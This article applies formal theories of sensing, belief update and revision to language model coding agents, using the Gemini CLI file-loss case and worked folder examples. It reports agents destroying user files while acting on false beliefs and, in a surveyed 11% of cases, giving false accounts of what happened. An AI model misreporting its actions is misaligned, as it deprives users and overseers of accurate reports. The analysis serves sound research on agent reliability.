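# Sensing Actions, Belief Update and State Tracking in Language Model Agents

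## The problem: acting without knowing what the action did

The field of reasoning about action and knowledge, which spans logic, philosophy and artificial intelligence, studies how an agent's beliefs about the world should change when it acts and when it observes. Logicians have built formal theories of both kinds of change since the 1980s, mostly for robots, planning programs and databases. The hard cases arise when an action can fail without the agent noticing. For example, a robot may close its gripper and lift without knowing whether it picked up the cup.

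Language model agents are a new application of the subject. In these agents, a large language model chooses actions, such as commands to run on a user's computer, and ordinary software carries them out. The agent usually cannot observe the computer directly, so it has to work out from the text its commands print whether the last command did what it was supposed to do.

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), he asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new sub-folder. The agent replied that it could not rename a folder from the inside, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. It ran mkdir, the command that creates a folder. According to Gupta's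 diagnosis, the command failed, but the agent went on to move the files as though the folder existed. He argued that when a file is moved to a destination that does not exist, Windows renames the file to the destination's name, so each file overwrote the one before it until only the last remained. The agent never checked whether the folder had appeared, a step Gupta calls a "read-after-write" check. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the event to 21 July and links to Gupta's own report on GitHub, which includes a purported log of the session.

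The diagnosis is Gupta's, and he hedged it. In a passage that readers quoted on Hacker News, he wrote that he knew next to nothing about the Windows command line and had used an AI to help with the analysis. Several readers did not accept that the files had been overwritten. One pointed out that overwriting should have left a file with the folder's name, but the session's output showed none. Another said that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single file name.

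Microsoft's manuals partly support the doubters. According to Microsoft, if the destination folder is missing, the Windows PowerShell command Move-Item gives the first file the folder's name, and then an error message appears because the name is in use. Microsoft also says that the older move command asks before overwriting anything unless it runs from a batch script, and one reader suggested that the agent may have run its commands that way. So repeated overwriting can happen on Windows but is not the usual outcome, and how Gupta's files vanished remains unclear. It is also unclear why mkdir failed, though one reader guessed that the new folder lay outside the area where the agent was allowed to write. Still, neither Gupta's account nor these objections mention the agent checking that the folder existed before it moved files there.

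*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 68% of the reports that show how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account of what had happened. In one report, the agent's shell lost track of its current folder after the user interrupted it, and a delete command meant for a build sub-folder ran in the project's top folder instead. These percentages are weak evidence of how agents behave in general, because people seldom have reason to complain when an agent notices a failed command in time.

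Newer models still have this problem. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* on a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. This agent acted on a false belief about the state of the computer, and its action would have been harmless had the belief been true.

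### The folder example

In a simplified version of Gupta's case, an agent has to create a folder called Archive and move some files into it. It does not know whether it has permission to create the folder or whether the folder exists. P stands for "permission granted" and E for "folder exists". Logicians call P and E fluents, which are facts whose truth can change as agents act. A state assigns true or false to every fluent, so two fluents allow four states and ten allow 1,024.

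Creating a folder and moving a file are physical actions, meaning they change the world. Each has a precondition, which must hold for the action to have its intended effect. The rules are as follows.

- Creating the folder works only if P holds, and its effect is that E becomes true. If P does not hold, the command changes nothing. A folder that already exists stays where it is.
- Moving a file works if E holds, and the file ends up in the folder. If E does not hold, the command renames the file to "Archive" and overwrites whatever already has that name.
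- Neither action changes P.

These rules are stipulated, based on Gupta's diagnosis and the guess about permission, and real Windows commands behave differently in the ways just described. The agent can issue either command whether or not its precondition holds, but the command has a different effect when the precondition doesn't hold.

Suppose there are three files (a report, some notes and a budget) and no folder, because the agent's attempt to create one called Archive failed. The first move renames the report to Archive. Nothing is lost yet, and renaming the file back would fix the mistake. The second move overwrites the report with the notes, and the third overwrites the notes with the budget. With n files, the agent loses n − 1 of them. Checking the disk once between the failed creation and the second move would let the agent save every file.

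Real runs have such stretches too. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs of coding agents on a benchmark of command-line tasks. For each run, they marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. In half the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. Half were past recovery by around step 12, and half had shown a visible sign of trouble by around step 16. The typical agent therefore had several steps in which to repair the mistake, but no visible sign of trouble to prompt it. Zhao and colleagues trace most of the failures to epistemic errors, which roughly means that the agent mishandled information, rather than lacking a skill or working in a broken environment. The seven models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 5, are well behind current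 ones, so the exact step numbers probably do not carry over.

What should the agent in the folder example believe after it has issued the create command and before it has seen any result? Its belief state is the set of states that it cannot rule out. At the start that set has all four members, and the rules carry each of them forward:

| Permission (P) | Folder before (E) | Folder after the create command | What the next move does |
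|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | puts the file in the folder |
| yes | no | yes | puts the file in the folder |
| no | yes | yes | puts the file in the folder |
| no | no | no | renames the file to "Archive" |

The top two rows end in the same state, so four possibilities have become three. From the rules alone, the agent can now exclude one combination, permission without a folder. It cannot exclude the bottom row, where the files go missing. Nor can it infer how likely that row is from its being one of three states, because a set of states contains no probabilities. On Gupta's diagnosis, Gemini CLI behaved like an agent whose belief state contained only one state, in which the folder exists. Moving the files was sensible given that belief, so it would be wrong to describe the agent as uncertain and reckless.

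To shrink the set without guessing, the agent needs a sensing action, which changes what the agent knows but leaves the world unchanged. For example, it can list the folders on the disk. If Archive is not on the list, only the bottom row remains possible, and the agent can infer that it lacked permission. If Archive is on the list, the moves are safe, but the agent still cannot tell whether it had permission or the folder already existed. The formal theories treat sensing like any other action, except that it affects the agent's knowledge instead of the disk.

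The rules above also don't state what an action leaves unchanged, for example that creating a folder does not alter the text of the budget, or that moving the report does not move the notes. People take this for granted, but it does not follow in a logical theory, where "E becomes true" implies nothing about any other fluent. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes drew attention to this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem. The problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without writing a separate sentence for every pair of action and fluent. A hundred actions and a thousand fluents would require up to 100,000 such sentences, nearly all of them stating that nothing changes. The same problem arises for knowledge. Creating a folder should not make the agent forget what it has read in the budget, or give it any information about permissions elsewhere on the disk.

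### World, record and computation

A language model agent has a text instead of the belief state that the agent in the folder example has. Zhong and colleagues describe the cycle that produces this text. It starts with a user's request, which the model receives along with descriptions of the available tools, such as one that reads files and one that runs shell commands. The model emits a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. A program around the model, called the harness, executes the call, sometimes after asking the user for approval, and returns the result to the model, which reads it and emits another call. A session can run through hundreds of these rounds.

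The model's record is the transcript of actions and results that it is shown, and a receipt is the message that a tool returns after an action. After one round of the folder example, the record holds the request, the create command and a receipt. The receipt may be a confirmation, an error message or an empty message, since many commands print nothing when they succeed.

The world, the record, and what the model computes from the record are therefore distinct, and any of them can be inconsistent with the others.

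An agent's record stops matching the world whenever a tool's message leaves out something the action did. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an innocuous-looking build command that runs a malicious script, which reads the user's private key and changes the shell's settings. A message can also be false. In one of their reports, an editing tool failed to find the passage it was supposed to replace, emptied the file, and returned a message that it had undone the change. Even a true message becomes outdated if another program deletes the folder a minute later. Records also lose information when harnesses compress long sessions to fit the amount of text a model can take in. Zhong and colleagues count 28 reports in which a user's instructions dropped out of the model's view in this way.

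The model's computation can also differ from the record. The record may contain an error message, and the model may still make its next tool call as if the action had succeeded. Sometimes the difference is helpful. A model may treat a suspicious confirmation as doubtful and check whether the action worked, in which case its computation is closer to the actual state of the world than the record is.

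It is not clear which of these gaps caused Gupta's loss. The agent suggested in its apology that mkdir had "likely failed silently". If so, the record contained no sign of the failure, and the gap was between the world and the record. But WinBuzzer writes that the agent failed to recognise an unsuccessful operation, which is equally consistent with the model overlooking an error message in the record. The apology is weak evidence either way, because the model wrote it afterwards and hedged it with "likely".

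This difference affects the remedy. When receipts omit or misreport what an action did, either the agent has to check for itself or its tools have to return better receipts. Zhong and colleagues took the second approach with YoloFS, a filesystem that shows an agent what each command did to the files and lets it undo the changes. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8; in the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task. This is decent evidence that missing information accounts for a good share of such failures. Better receipts help much less when a model overlooks an error already on its record, because the fault then lies in how the model infers the present state from past actions and messages.

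## Sensing as an action: how knowledge changes

Crossing out rows in a table works for one folder and two fluents. A general theory needs a rule that gives the belief state resulting from any action in any belief state, whether the action changes the disk, reports on it or does both. The best-known such rule goes back to Robert Moore's 1979 doctoral thesis at MIT.

Most planning programs of the 1970s assumed complete knowledge of the problem. Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, a revised version of his thesis, used a locked safe to show the problem with this assumption. To open the safe, a person has to know the combination or have a way to find it, such as reading it off a piece of paper. A program that assumed complete knowledge would miss this requirement and conclude that anyone can open the safe, because some combination opens it and anyone can turn a dial.

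Moore objected to planners that would represent an agent's knowledge as a list of facts, with each action adding some and removing others, roughly as the program STRIPS represented the physical world. His reason was that an agent usually infers the important result of a test instead of observing it. Someone who dips litmus paper in a solution sees that the paper is red, and infers that the solution is acid from the colour, from knowing how litmus works, and from knowing that this strip has just been in this solution. A visitor who finds a red strip on the table learns nothing about the solution. A designer could add "knows whether the solution is acid" to the effects of dipping, but then the designer has done the inference, and has to do it again for every other test.

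Moore instead adopted the possible-worlds account of knowledge from philosophical logic, in which an agent knows φ if φ is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows. His own contribution was to treat situations as the possible worlds. In the situation calculus, a logical language John McCarthy devised in the 1960s for reasoning about action, a situation is a history of actions from some initial state. S₀ is the actual initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation after the agent does a in s. Fluents take a situation as an argument, so E(s) means that the folder exists in s. Because worlds are situations, the theory can describe how the agent's next action changes each world that the agent cannot rule out.

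A relation B, for belief, picks out those worlds. B(s′, s) says that in s the agent thinks it might be in s′, and logicians then call s′ accessible from s. (Many papers write K instead of B.) The definition of knowledge becomes:

Knows(φ, s) ≡ ∀s′ [B(s′, s) → φ(s′)]

The agent knows φ in s if φ holds in every situation accessible from s. If φ holds in some accessible situations and not in others, the agent doesn't know whether φ holds. If the actual situation is accessible, everything the agent knows is true. The definition doesn't require this, and without it the agent can have false beliefs, so "knows" means "believes".

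In Moore's account, when an action brings no information, the situations accessible afterwards are exactly the results of doing that action in the situations accessible before. Even then, the agent learns that it has done the action. When the action also reveals whether φ holds, the agent keeps only the results that agree with the actual resulting situation about φ.

These rules handle the litmus test without special provision. In every situation that a chemist considers possible, the paper turns red if and only if the solution is acid, so the chemist drops every situation with an alkaline solution after seeing red paper. Because of the word "exactly", the rules also determine what an agent does not learn. Someone who has never heard of litmus keeps some situations in which an alkaline solution turns the paper red, and so still does not know whether the solution is acid.

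### What actions change and what they leave alone

Moore's rules specify which situations are accessible after an action, but not which fluents hold in them. To determine that, the theory needs a solution to the frame problem. Raymond Reiter published one in 1991, and the folder example is enough to show how it works.

Add a command that deletes the folder. The effects on E are then:

- If P(s), then E(do(create, s)). Creating the folder with permission makes it exist.
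- ¬E(do(delete, s)). Deleting the folder makes it not exist.

Neither statement says anything about E after the agent moves a file or lists the disk. Reiter's idea was to assume that the listed effects are all the effects there are. If the folder comes into existence, the action must have been a create command with permission, and if it disappears, the action must have been a delete command. With that assumption the two statements combine into one:

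E(do(a, s)) ≡ (a = create ∧ P(s)) ∨ (E(s) ∧ a ≠ delete)

The folder exists after an action if and only if the action was a create command with permission, or the folder already existed and the action was not a delete command. This is the successor state axiom for E. Substituting "list" or "move" for a gives E(do(list, s)) ≡ E(s) and E(do(move, s)) ≡ E(s), so no separate axioms are needed to state that these commands don't change whether the folder exists. No command affects permission, so the axiom for P is P(do(a, s)) ≡ P(s).

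Each fluent has one axiom, so a domain with a thousand fluents needs a thousand axioms, however many actions it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the narrow, technical problem as largely solved. Reiter's solution does, however, assume that the list of effects is complete. If a backup program can also delete the folder, the axiom for E is false until someone adds that program's actions to it.

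Reiter's theories also state a precondition for each action, Poss(a, s), where a designer would usually put permission. The axiom for E above instead makes permission a condition of the effect, because an agent can issue a create command that fails. Poss is true for every command in the rest of the example.

### An axiom for belief

An agent's actions change which situations are accessible to it, much as they change whether a folder exists. *The Frame Problem And Knowledge-Producing Actions* (Scherl and Levesque, 1993) therefore treats accessibility as a fluent with its own successor state axiom. Scherl and Levesque published a longer journal version, *Knowledge, Action, and the Frame Problem*, in 2003.

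Son and Baral (2001) explain in *Formalizing sensing actions* that the 1993 account kept Moore's division between physical and sensing actions. After a physical action, a situation s′ is accessible if it results from doing that action in a situation that was accessible before. For an action that senses a fluent f, that earlier situation must also agree with the actual one on the value of f.

Levesque (1996), in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, brought the two cases together with a new predicate, SF, short for "sensed fluent". SF(a, s) is the condition that action a reports on when the agent does it in s. The single axiom determines when B(s′, do(a, s)) is true, which means that the agent considers s′ possible after doing a in s. Here s is the situation the agent is actually in. Under the axiom, B(s′, do(a, s)) is true if and only if some situation s∗ meets all four of these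 conditions:

- B(s∗, s): the agent considered s∗ possible before it acted. Every situation in the new belief state therefore descends from one in the old belief state.
- s′ = do(a, s∗): s′ is what s∗ turns into when the agent does a. The action is the same one that the agent really did, so the agent always knows what it has done. The successor state axioms determine which fluents hold in s′.
- Poss(a, s∗): the precondition of a held in s∗. The agent drops any situation in which it could not have done a, which causes trouble if Poss means that the action works rather than that the agent can attempt it.
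- SF(a, s∗) ≡ SF(a, s): the action would have given the same report in s∗ as it gave in s. The agent drops every situation that would have produced a different report.

The last condition refers to the actual situation, but the agent only needs to see the report, not to know which situation is the actual one.

To apply the axiom, a designer must specify what each action senses. Listing the disk reports whether the folder exists, so SF(list, s) ≡ E(s). For an action that reports nothing, Lakemeyer and Levesque's *AOL* sets SF to TRUE in every situation, so the agent cannot use the result to rule any out.

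Suppose the agent knows at the start that there is no folder called Archive, but does not know whether it has permission to create one. Two situations are accessible, s₁ with permission and s₂ without it, and s₂ is the actual one. The agent issues the create command, which prints nothing whether or not it works, and then lists the disk's contents.

| Initial situation | Permission | Folder after the create command | Listing would show Archive | Accessible after the listing |
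|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| s₂ (actual) | no | no | no | yes |

The create command turns the two accessible situations into do(create, s₁), where the folder exists, and do(create, s₂), where it doesn't. Both remain accessible because the command returned no output that could distinguish them. The agent then runs list, and the output doesn't include Archive. In do(create, s₁) it would have, so the agent rules out that situation and is left with do(list, do(create, s₂)).

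In the one remaining situation, the folder does not exist and the agent lacks permission, so the agent knows both facts. The two commands together worked as a test for permission, although the agent never looked at any permission settings.

### Actions that also report

In the example, the agent needed a separate listing to find out whether its create command had worked. With SF, one action can both change the world and report on it, which would have taken two actions in the 1993 version. Moore had already remarked that probably every action in the real world sometimes brings information, because any physical process can go wrong. He thought planners should ignore this most of the time to keep planning simple. That simplification suits a robot stacking blocks better than it suits a language model agent, since a tool call normally changes something and returns a message in one step.

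Suppose the create command prints an error if there is no folder afterwards, and prints nothing otherwise. SF describes the situation before the action, so the designer has to translate "there is a folder afterwards" into a condition on the earlier situation. The successor state axiom for E gives this condition: SF(create, s) ≡ P(s) ∨ E(s). In the example, the command now prints an error, so the agent drops s₁ immediately and would learn nothing new from the listing. If s₁ had been the actual situation, the command would have printed nothing, and the agent could have dropped s₂.

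Empty output therefore proves success if the command always prints its errors, but it is no evidence of success if the command can fail silently. A "Success" message is also no evidence if the tool prints it whatever happens. This theory treats such a tool like an action that reports nothing, rather than as a faulty sensor, because its SF is TRUE in every situation. An agent that knows this will ignore the message and list the files on disk. If mkdir did fail silently in Gupta's session, the missing error message gave Gemini CLI no reason to think that the folder existed.

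### Memory, foresight and regression

Scherl and Levesque proved that, in their account, sensing actions change no fluent except accessibility. In the folder example, the successor state axioms do not contain the listing command, so listing leaves the files and the permission unchanged. They also proved that a physical action changes what the agent knows only in ways that follow from its knowledge of the action's effects. An agent that has listed the disk and seen Archive still knows that the folder exists after it moves the report, because moving a file leaves E unchanged in every accessible situation.

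Scherl and Levesque describe memory as a side effect of the axiom. The agent goes on knowing a fact until something relevant to it changes. An example by Lakemeyer and Levesque shows how the agent can lose knowledge. A robot stands 6 units from a wall, and its sonar detects whether the wall is less than 10 units away. The robot does not know whether the wall is that close until it reads the sonar. If it then moves one unit towards the wall, it still knows that the wall is less than 10 units away. If it moves one unit away instead, the distance is 7 units, but the robot no longer knows that it is less than 10. The sonar reading was consistent with a starting distance of 9 units, in which case the robot would now be 10 units away.

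To prove that the robot does not know something, Lakemeyer and Levesque had to state that the axioms are all the robot knows. Otherwise, it might know something about its position that is not in the axioms.

Before the robot in this example reads the sonar, it also knows that it will know afterwards whether the wall is close. Planning depends on this kind of foresight, as Son and Baral show with a high-security door. Pushing the door opens it if it is unlocked and jams it for good if it is locked. Flipping the lock unlocks a locked door and locks an unlocked one. If an agent doesn't know whether the door is locked, no fixed sequence of pushes and flips is sure to open it, because however many times the agent flips the lock before the first push, the door will be locked in one of the two cases. The agent has to check the lock before it can follow a plan to push if the door is unlocked and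 otherwise flip the lock and then push, because without checking it can't tell which branch to follow.

In the folder example, the corresponding plan is to create the folder, list the disk, and move the files only if Archive is there. Before the agent acts, one can ask whether it will know that the folder exists after the first two steps. Reiter showed how to answer such questions about ordinary fluents by regression, which works backwards through the actions and replaces each statement about a later situation with an equivalent statement about the one before. Scherl and Levesque extended regression to knowledge.

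Assume that the actual situation is accessible at the start. The regression goes like this:

1. A listing reveals whether the folder exists, so the agent knows afterwards that it exists just in case it did exist when the agent listed the disk. Knows(E, do(list, do(create, S₀))) reduces to E(do(create, S₀)).
2. By the successor state axiom for E, E(do(create, S₀)) reduces to P(S₀) ∨ E(S₀).

The agent will know that the folder exists if and only if it had permission at the start or the folder was already there. Applying regression to the claim that the agent will know whether the folder exists yields a statement that is true in every situation. The agent can therefore be sure in advance that listing the disk will show whether the folder is there.

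Regressed formulas can become very long in realistic cases because, as Belle (2020) points out in *Logic, Probability and Action*, their length can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Belle suggests that a long-lived agent may do better to update a description of the current state after each action, a method logicians call progression. However, the updated description generally requires second-order logic, which is stronger than first-order logic because it can quantify over properties as well as objects. Logicians have found many special cases in which first-order logic is enough.

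### What the account takes for granted

This theory assumes that sensors never make mistakes. If a listing omits Archive, the agent rules out every situation in which the folder exists, and no later observation can restore them. Hofmann (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, calls such assumptions unrealistic for real machines, because their sensing is always noisy and the outcomes of their actions are never certain. A robot's lower-level software can hide some of this uncertainty from the planning program, but not all of it. If the robot drops an object and cannot pick things up off the floor, the software has to report the failure to the planning program.

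The assumption is more reasonable on a computer. A command that lists a folder is about as reliable as a sensor can be, and an agent can often check again. Receipts are less reliable. For example, the editing tool described by Zhong and colleagues emptied a file but reported that it had undone the change. An agent that followed the axiom and trusted the tool would have dropped the actual situation from its belief state. Assigning probabilities to situations, instead of keeping a set of accessible ones, allows for noisy sensors, but an agent also needs a reasonable estimate of how often its tools misreport.

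The account also has no way for an agent to take in evidence that contradicts its beliefs. Suppose an agent is certain the Archive folder exists, as Gemini CLI seemed to be, but lists the disk and doesn't find it. Every accessible situation would have produced a different listing, so the agent drops them all. Knowledge is defined as truth in every accessible situation, and no situation remains in which a statement could be false, so the agent now knows everything, including both that the folder exists and that it doesn't.

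The axiom can only remove situations or carry them forward. An agent's knowledge can lapse, as the robot's did when it backed away from the wall, but the agent can never regain a possibility that it has wrongly excluded. An agent whose belief state includes the actual situation at the start never drops it, because the actual situation always agrees with the sensing result. But a language model agent can easily start a task with a false assumption about the user's disk, and it then needs belief revision to restore the possibilities it had dismissed.

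Another assumption is that the agent knows what its actions do. Lakemeyer and Levesque make this explicit by stating the axioms about actions twice, once as true of the actual situation and its successors and once as what the agent knows. The two sets of axioms can differ. For example, an agent might believe that moving a file to a missing folder produces an error and leaves the file alone. If the command instead renames the file, the file keeps its old name in every situation the agent considers possible, and the agent is wrong about the disk though it has misread nothing. This assumption matters a good deal for language model agents. Readers of Gupta's account disagreed about what the Windows move commands do when the destination is missing, and a model trained on such text may well have learned more than one answer.

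Logicians have begun to relax this assumption. *Reasoning about Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) gives a new successor state axiom for an agent that may not know how the environment reacts to its actions but can find out by sensing.

Finally, the agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. If φ holds in every accessible situation and φ implies ψ, then ψ holds in all of them too, however long the proof. The agent also knows every theorem of logic. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. No real agent comes close to it, because it would take too much computation. Son and Baral represent the actual state together with the set of states that the agent considers possible, and with n fluents there are 2 to the power (2ⁿ + n) such combinations. There are 64 for the two fluents of the folder example, but for ten fluents the number has 312 digits.

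Son and Baral also developed approximations that mark each fluent as true, false or unknown, which requires only 3ⁿ states, or 59,049 for ten fluents. The approximations are sound, meaning that they never lead to a wrong conclusion, but they can lose the connections between fluents. After the silent create command in the worked example, the agent does not know whether it has permission (P) or whether the folder exists (E), but it knows that both are true or both are false. A table that marks P and E as unknown omits this connection, so an agent that relied on the table alone could learn from the listing that the folder was missing without learning that it lacked permission.

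Logical omniscience may be the most misleading of these assumptions for language model agents. An agent that fits the theory and receives the message "permission denied" immediately knows that the folder is missing and that moving the files would destroy all but one of them. A language model can read the same message and still act as though the folder existed. The theory cannot describe an agent that has the evidence but doesn't draw the conclusion, because after the message the situations in which the folder exists are no longer accessible. Zhao and colleagues found that most failed runs of coding agents came from mishandled information, which suggests that lapses of this general kind are common, at least in the older models they studied.

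## Revising a belief and updating it

An agent may be certain that the Archive folder exists, then list the disk and not find it. Either the folder never existed, or something has since deleted it. If it never existed, the files the agent has already "moved" there have overwritten one another, but if something deleted it, they were safe until then.

Logicians say that an agent revises its beliefs when new information shows that its picture of an unchanged world was wrong, and updates them when the world has changed. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of revision, known as AGM after their initials, in 1985. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave update its standard form in 1991, building on earlier work by Keller and Winslett, as Aravanis and Koutras (2026) recount in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*. Katsuno and Mendelzon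 consider most changes to databases to be updates, and *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) gives the example of a 5% rise in an employee's salary.

Revision is difficult because logic can show that some belief must be given up without showing which one. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) illustrates this with someone who believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. This person infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal, then learns that it is in Brazil. Any one of the three beliefs could be wrong. AGM provides postulates, which are conditions that any reasonable way of choosing must meet, but they do not determine which belief to give up.

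### The postulates that differ

Let κ be the agent's belief state, represented as a set of states, and let [φ] be the set of states in which φ is true. Revising κ by φ gives the belief state κ ∗ φ, and updating κ by φ gives κ ⋄ φ. The main postulates compare as follows.

| | Revision | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent accept φ? | Yes: κ ∗ φ ⊆ [φ] | Yes: κ ⋄ φ ⊆ [φ] |
| When does the agent simply keep the old states in which φ holds? | Whenever there are any: if κ ∩ [φ] ≠ ∅, then κ ∗ φ = κ ∩ [φ] | When φ holds in all of them: if κ ⊆ [φ], then κ ⋄ φ = κ |
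| Is the result consistent? | Yes, if φ is | Yes, if φ and κ both are |
| What if several states are possible? | No special rule | Treat them separately: (κ₁ ∪ κ₂) ⋄ φ = (κ₁ ⋄ φ) ∪ (κ₂ ⋄ φ) |

When an agent revises its beliefs with information compatible with them, it rules out the states in which that information is false, as it does after sensing under the axiom for B. When it updates, it works out what each state it considers possible turns into and pools the results. An agent whose beliefs have become inconsistent, so that it considers no state possible, can recover by revision but not by update, since there are no states left to carry forward.

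Both theories also require logically equivalent sentences to have the same effect. Revising by φ ∧ ψ must give the same result as revising by φ and then removing the states in which ψ is false, provided that some states remain. For update, any state left by this two-step procedure must also result from updating by φ ∧ ψ, which may also produce other states. Two further update postulates specify when different sentences must give the same result and how to handle "φ or ψ" when the agent knows the exact state. Logicians disagree about several of the update postulates, and Herzig and Rifi (1999) argue for rejecting two of them in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*.

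According to Aravanis (2021), Katsuno and Mendelzon introduced update because AGM gave the wrong answer in an example about a book and a magazine. An agent knows that exactly one of the two is on the table, but not which one. In one version, someone tells the agent that the book is on the table, and in the other, a robot puts the book on the table.

| State the agent considers possible | After learning that the book is on the table | After the robot puts the book on the table |
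|---|---|---|
| Only the book is there | Only the book is there | Only the book is there |
| Only the magazine is there | Ruled out | Both are there |

The new sentence is "the book is on the table" in both versions. The agent can conclude that the magazine is not there if it learns this sentence, but not if the robot makes it true, because the robot would have put the book down whether or not the magazine was there. AGM still requires the agent to rule out the magazine in both versions, since the new sentence is compatible with what the agent believed.

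Update works state by state because an action changes whichever state is the actual one, and doing it provides no evidence about which one that was. *Belief Update Revisited* (Lang, 2007) compares an update to sending out a robot with orders to make φ true, whatever it finds, and not to report back. Revision can't work state by state. Suppose an agent is sure that either the book or the magazine is there, but not both, and then learns that the book is. It has no reason to consider that both are there, because it had excluded that state and already had one that fits the news, in which only the book is there. Revising each state separately would keep open the possibility that both are there, because someone who was sure that only the magazine was there, and then learned that the book was, might well conclude that both were.

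### Plausibility rankings

When new information rules out every state the agent considered possible, the agent needs a way to choose among the states it had dismissed. In 1988 Wolfgang Spohn proposed plausibility rankings, which give each state a number, with 0 for the most plausible. The agent believes whatever holds in all the states ranked 0. To revise by φ, it finds the lowest-ranked states in which φ is true and believes whatever holds in all of them. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that every revision method that satisfies the AGM postulates is equivalent to using an ordering of this kind. Update needs a separate ordering for each state, representing how easily the world could change from that state to others.

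The postulates don't specify where a ranking comes from, and Almeida and Casals list this among the obstacles to using AGM in practice. A designer has to decide, for example, whether a folder is more likely to be missing because of a lack of permission or a full disk.

In 2000, Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues, in *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, added a ranking to Scherl and Levesque's theory. They kept the axiom for the accessibility relation B, but gave each situation a plausibility pl(s) and changed the definition of belief. If m(s) is the lowest number that pl gives to any situation accessible from s, the new definition amounts to:

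Bel(φ, s) ≡ ∀s′ [(B(s′, s) ∧ pl(s′) = m(s)) → φ(s′)]

The agent believes φ if φ holds in the most plausible accessible situations, even if φ is false in less plausible ones. Actions don't affect plausibility, so pl(do(a, s)) = pl(s).

Ranking situations by plausibility fixes the problem of the missing folder. Suppose the agent considers two situations possible, one with the Archive folder, ranked 0, and a less plausible one without it, ranked 1. The agent therefore believes the folder exists. When the listing doesn't show Archive, the agent drops the situation ranked 0. The other situation is now the most plausible, so the agent believes there is no folder, and its beliefs stay consistent.

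The agent also knows that its earlier belief was wrong, because each situation includes its history, and in the remaining situation the folder was already missing before the listing. Shapiro and colleagues prove that whenever a sensing action overturns a belief in φ without affecting φ itself, the agent concludes that φ was already false and that it had wrongly believed φ. After a delete command, the agent would instead conclude that its belief had been correct until the deletion.

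A revision can itself be mistaken. In Shapiro and colleagues' example, the lights are on in both of two rooms. The agent is in room 2, but it believes that it is in room 1 and that the light there is off. It senses light and concludes that the light in room 1 is on. Then it checks which room it is in and finds that it is in room 2. It no longer has a belief about the light in room 1, because the reading came from room 2. It then walks into room 1, senses again, and correctly believes that the light there is on.

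Shapiro and colleagues keep the plausibility ranking of situations fixed as the agent learns. Suppose that a cat is most likely asleep, but will most likely be awake after the phone rings. They represent this by adding a fluent for whether the ringer is loud enough to wake the cat, and ranking situations with a loud ringer as more plausible. They had tried changing the ranking after sensing, but the natural ways of doing so produced odd results. Under one scheme, an agent could believe that a light was off and also that it would believe the light was on once it had checked.

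The theory still assumes accurate sensors, and the agent can never reconsider a situation it has ruled out. If no accessible situation fits what the agent senses, its beliefs become inconsistent, as before. The agent can avoid this by starting with enough situations, including implausible ones. For an agent on someone else's computer, that means treating almost nothing about the disk as certain at the start.

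### Observations that bear on the past

Agents act and observe in turn, so they need both update and revision. In *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, Hunter and Delgrande (2011) use Moore's litmus test to show that the obvious procedure, updating after each action and revising after each observation, can go wrong.

The ordinary test causes no trouble, because a chemist who sees the paper turn red just rules out alkali. Now suppose that the white paper might be ordinary paper, although the chemist believes that it is litmus paper. The chemist dips it and it stays white. The step-by-step procedure gives:

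1. Update by the dip. The litmus paper is red and the beaker holds acid, or the litmus paper is blue and the beaker holds alkali.
2. Revise by "the paper is white". This contradicts both states, so the chemist moves to the most similar states with white paper. In these, the paper is white litmus paper, and the beaker holds acid or alkali.

But freshly dipped litmus paper can't be white. AGM allows this result because its postulates contain nothing about what dipping does. The sensible conclusion is that the paper was never litmus paper and the test revealed nothing about the beaker.

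Hunter and Delgrande get this result with a procedure they call belief evolution. It translates the observation into a condition on the state before the action, revises the old beliefs by that condition, and only then applies the action:

κ₀ = κ ∗ φ⁻¹(a)  
κ₁ = κ₀ ⋄ a

φ⁻¹(a) is the set of states from which action a leads to φ, and κ₀ ⋄ a is the set of states that a produces from those in κ₀. In the example, the paper can be white after dipping only if it isn't litmus paper. The chemist therefore revises the initial belief to "this is ordinary paper, and the beaker holds acid or alkali". Dipping ordinary paper changes nothing, so this is also the final belief.

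The folder example has the same structure. Suppose the agent believes that it has permission and that there is no Archive folder. It issues the create command and then lists the disk, but the listing shows no Archive folder.

| | Step by step | Belief evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the command | Permission, no folder | Permission, no folder |
| First step | Update by the command: permission, folder | Revise the old belief, given that the command led to no folder: no permission, no folder |
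| Second step | Revise by "no folder", changing as little as possible: permission, no folder | Update by the command: no permission, no folder |

The step-by-step agent still believes that it has permission and that there is no folder, so it has good reason to issue the same command again and could repeat it forever. The other agent has learned why the command did nothing.

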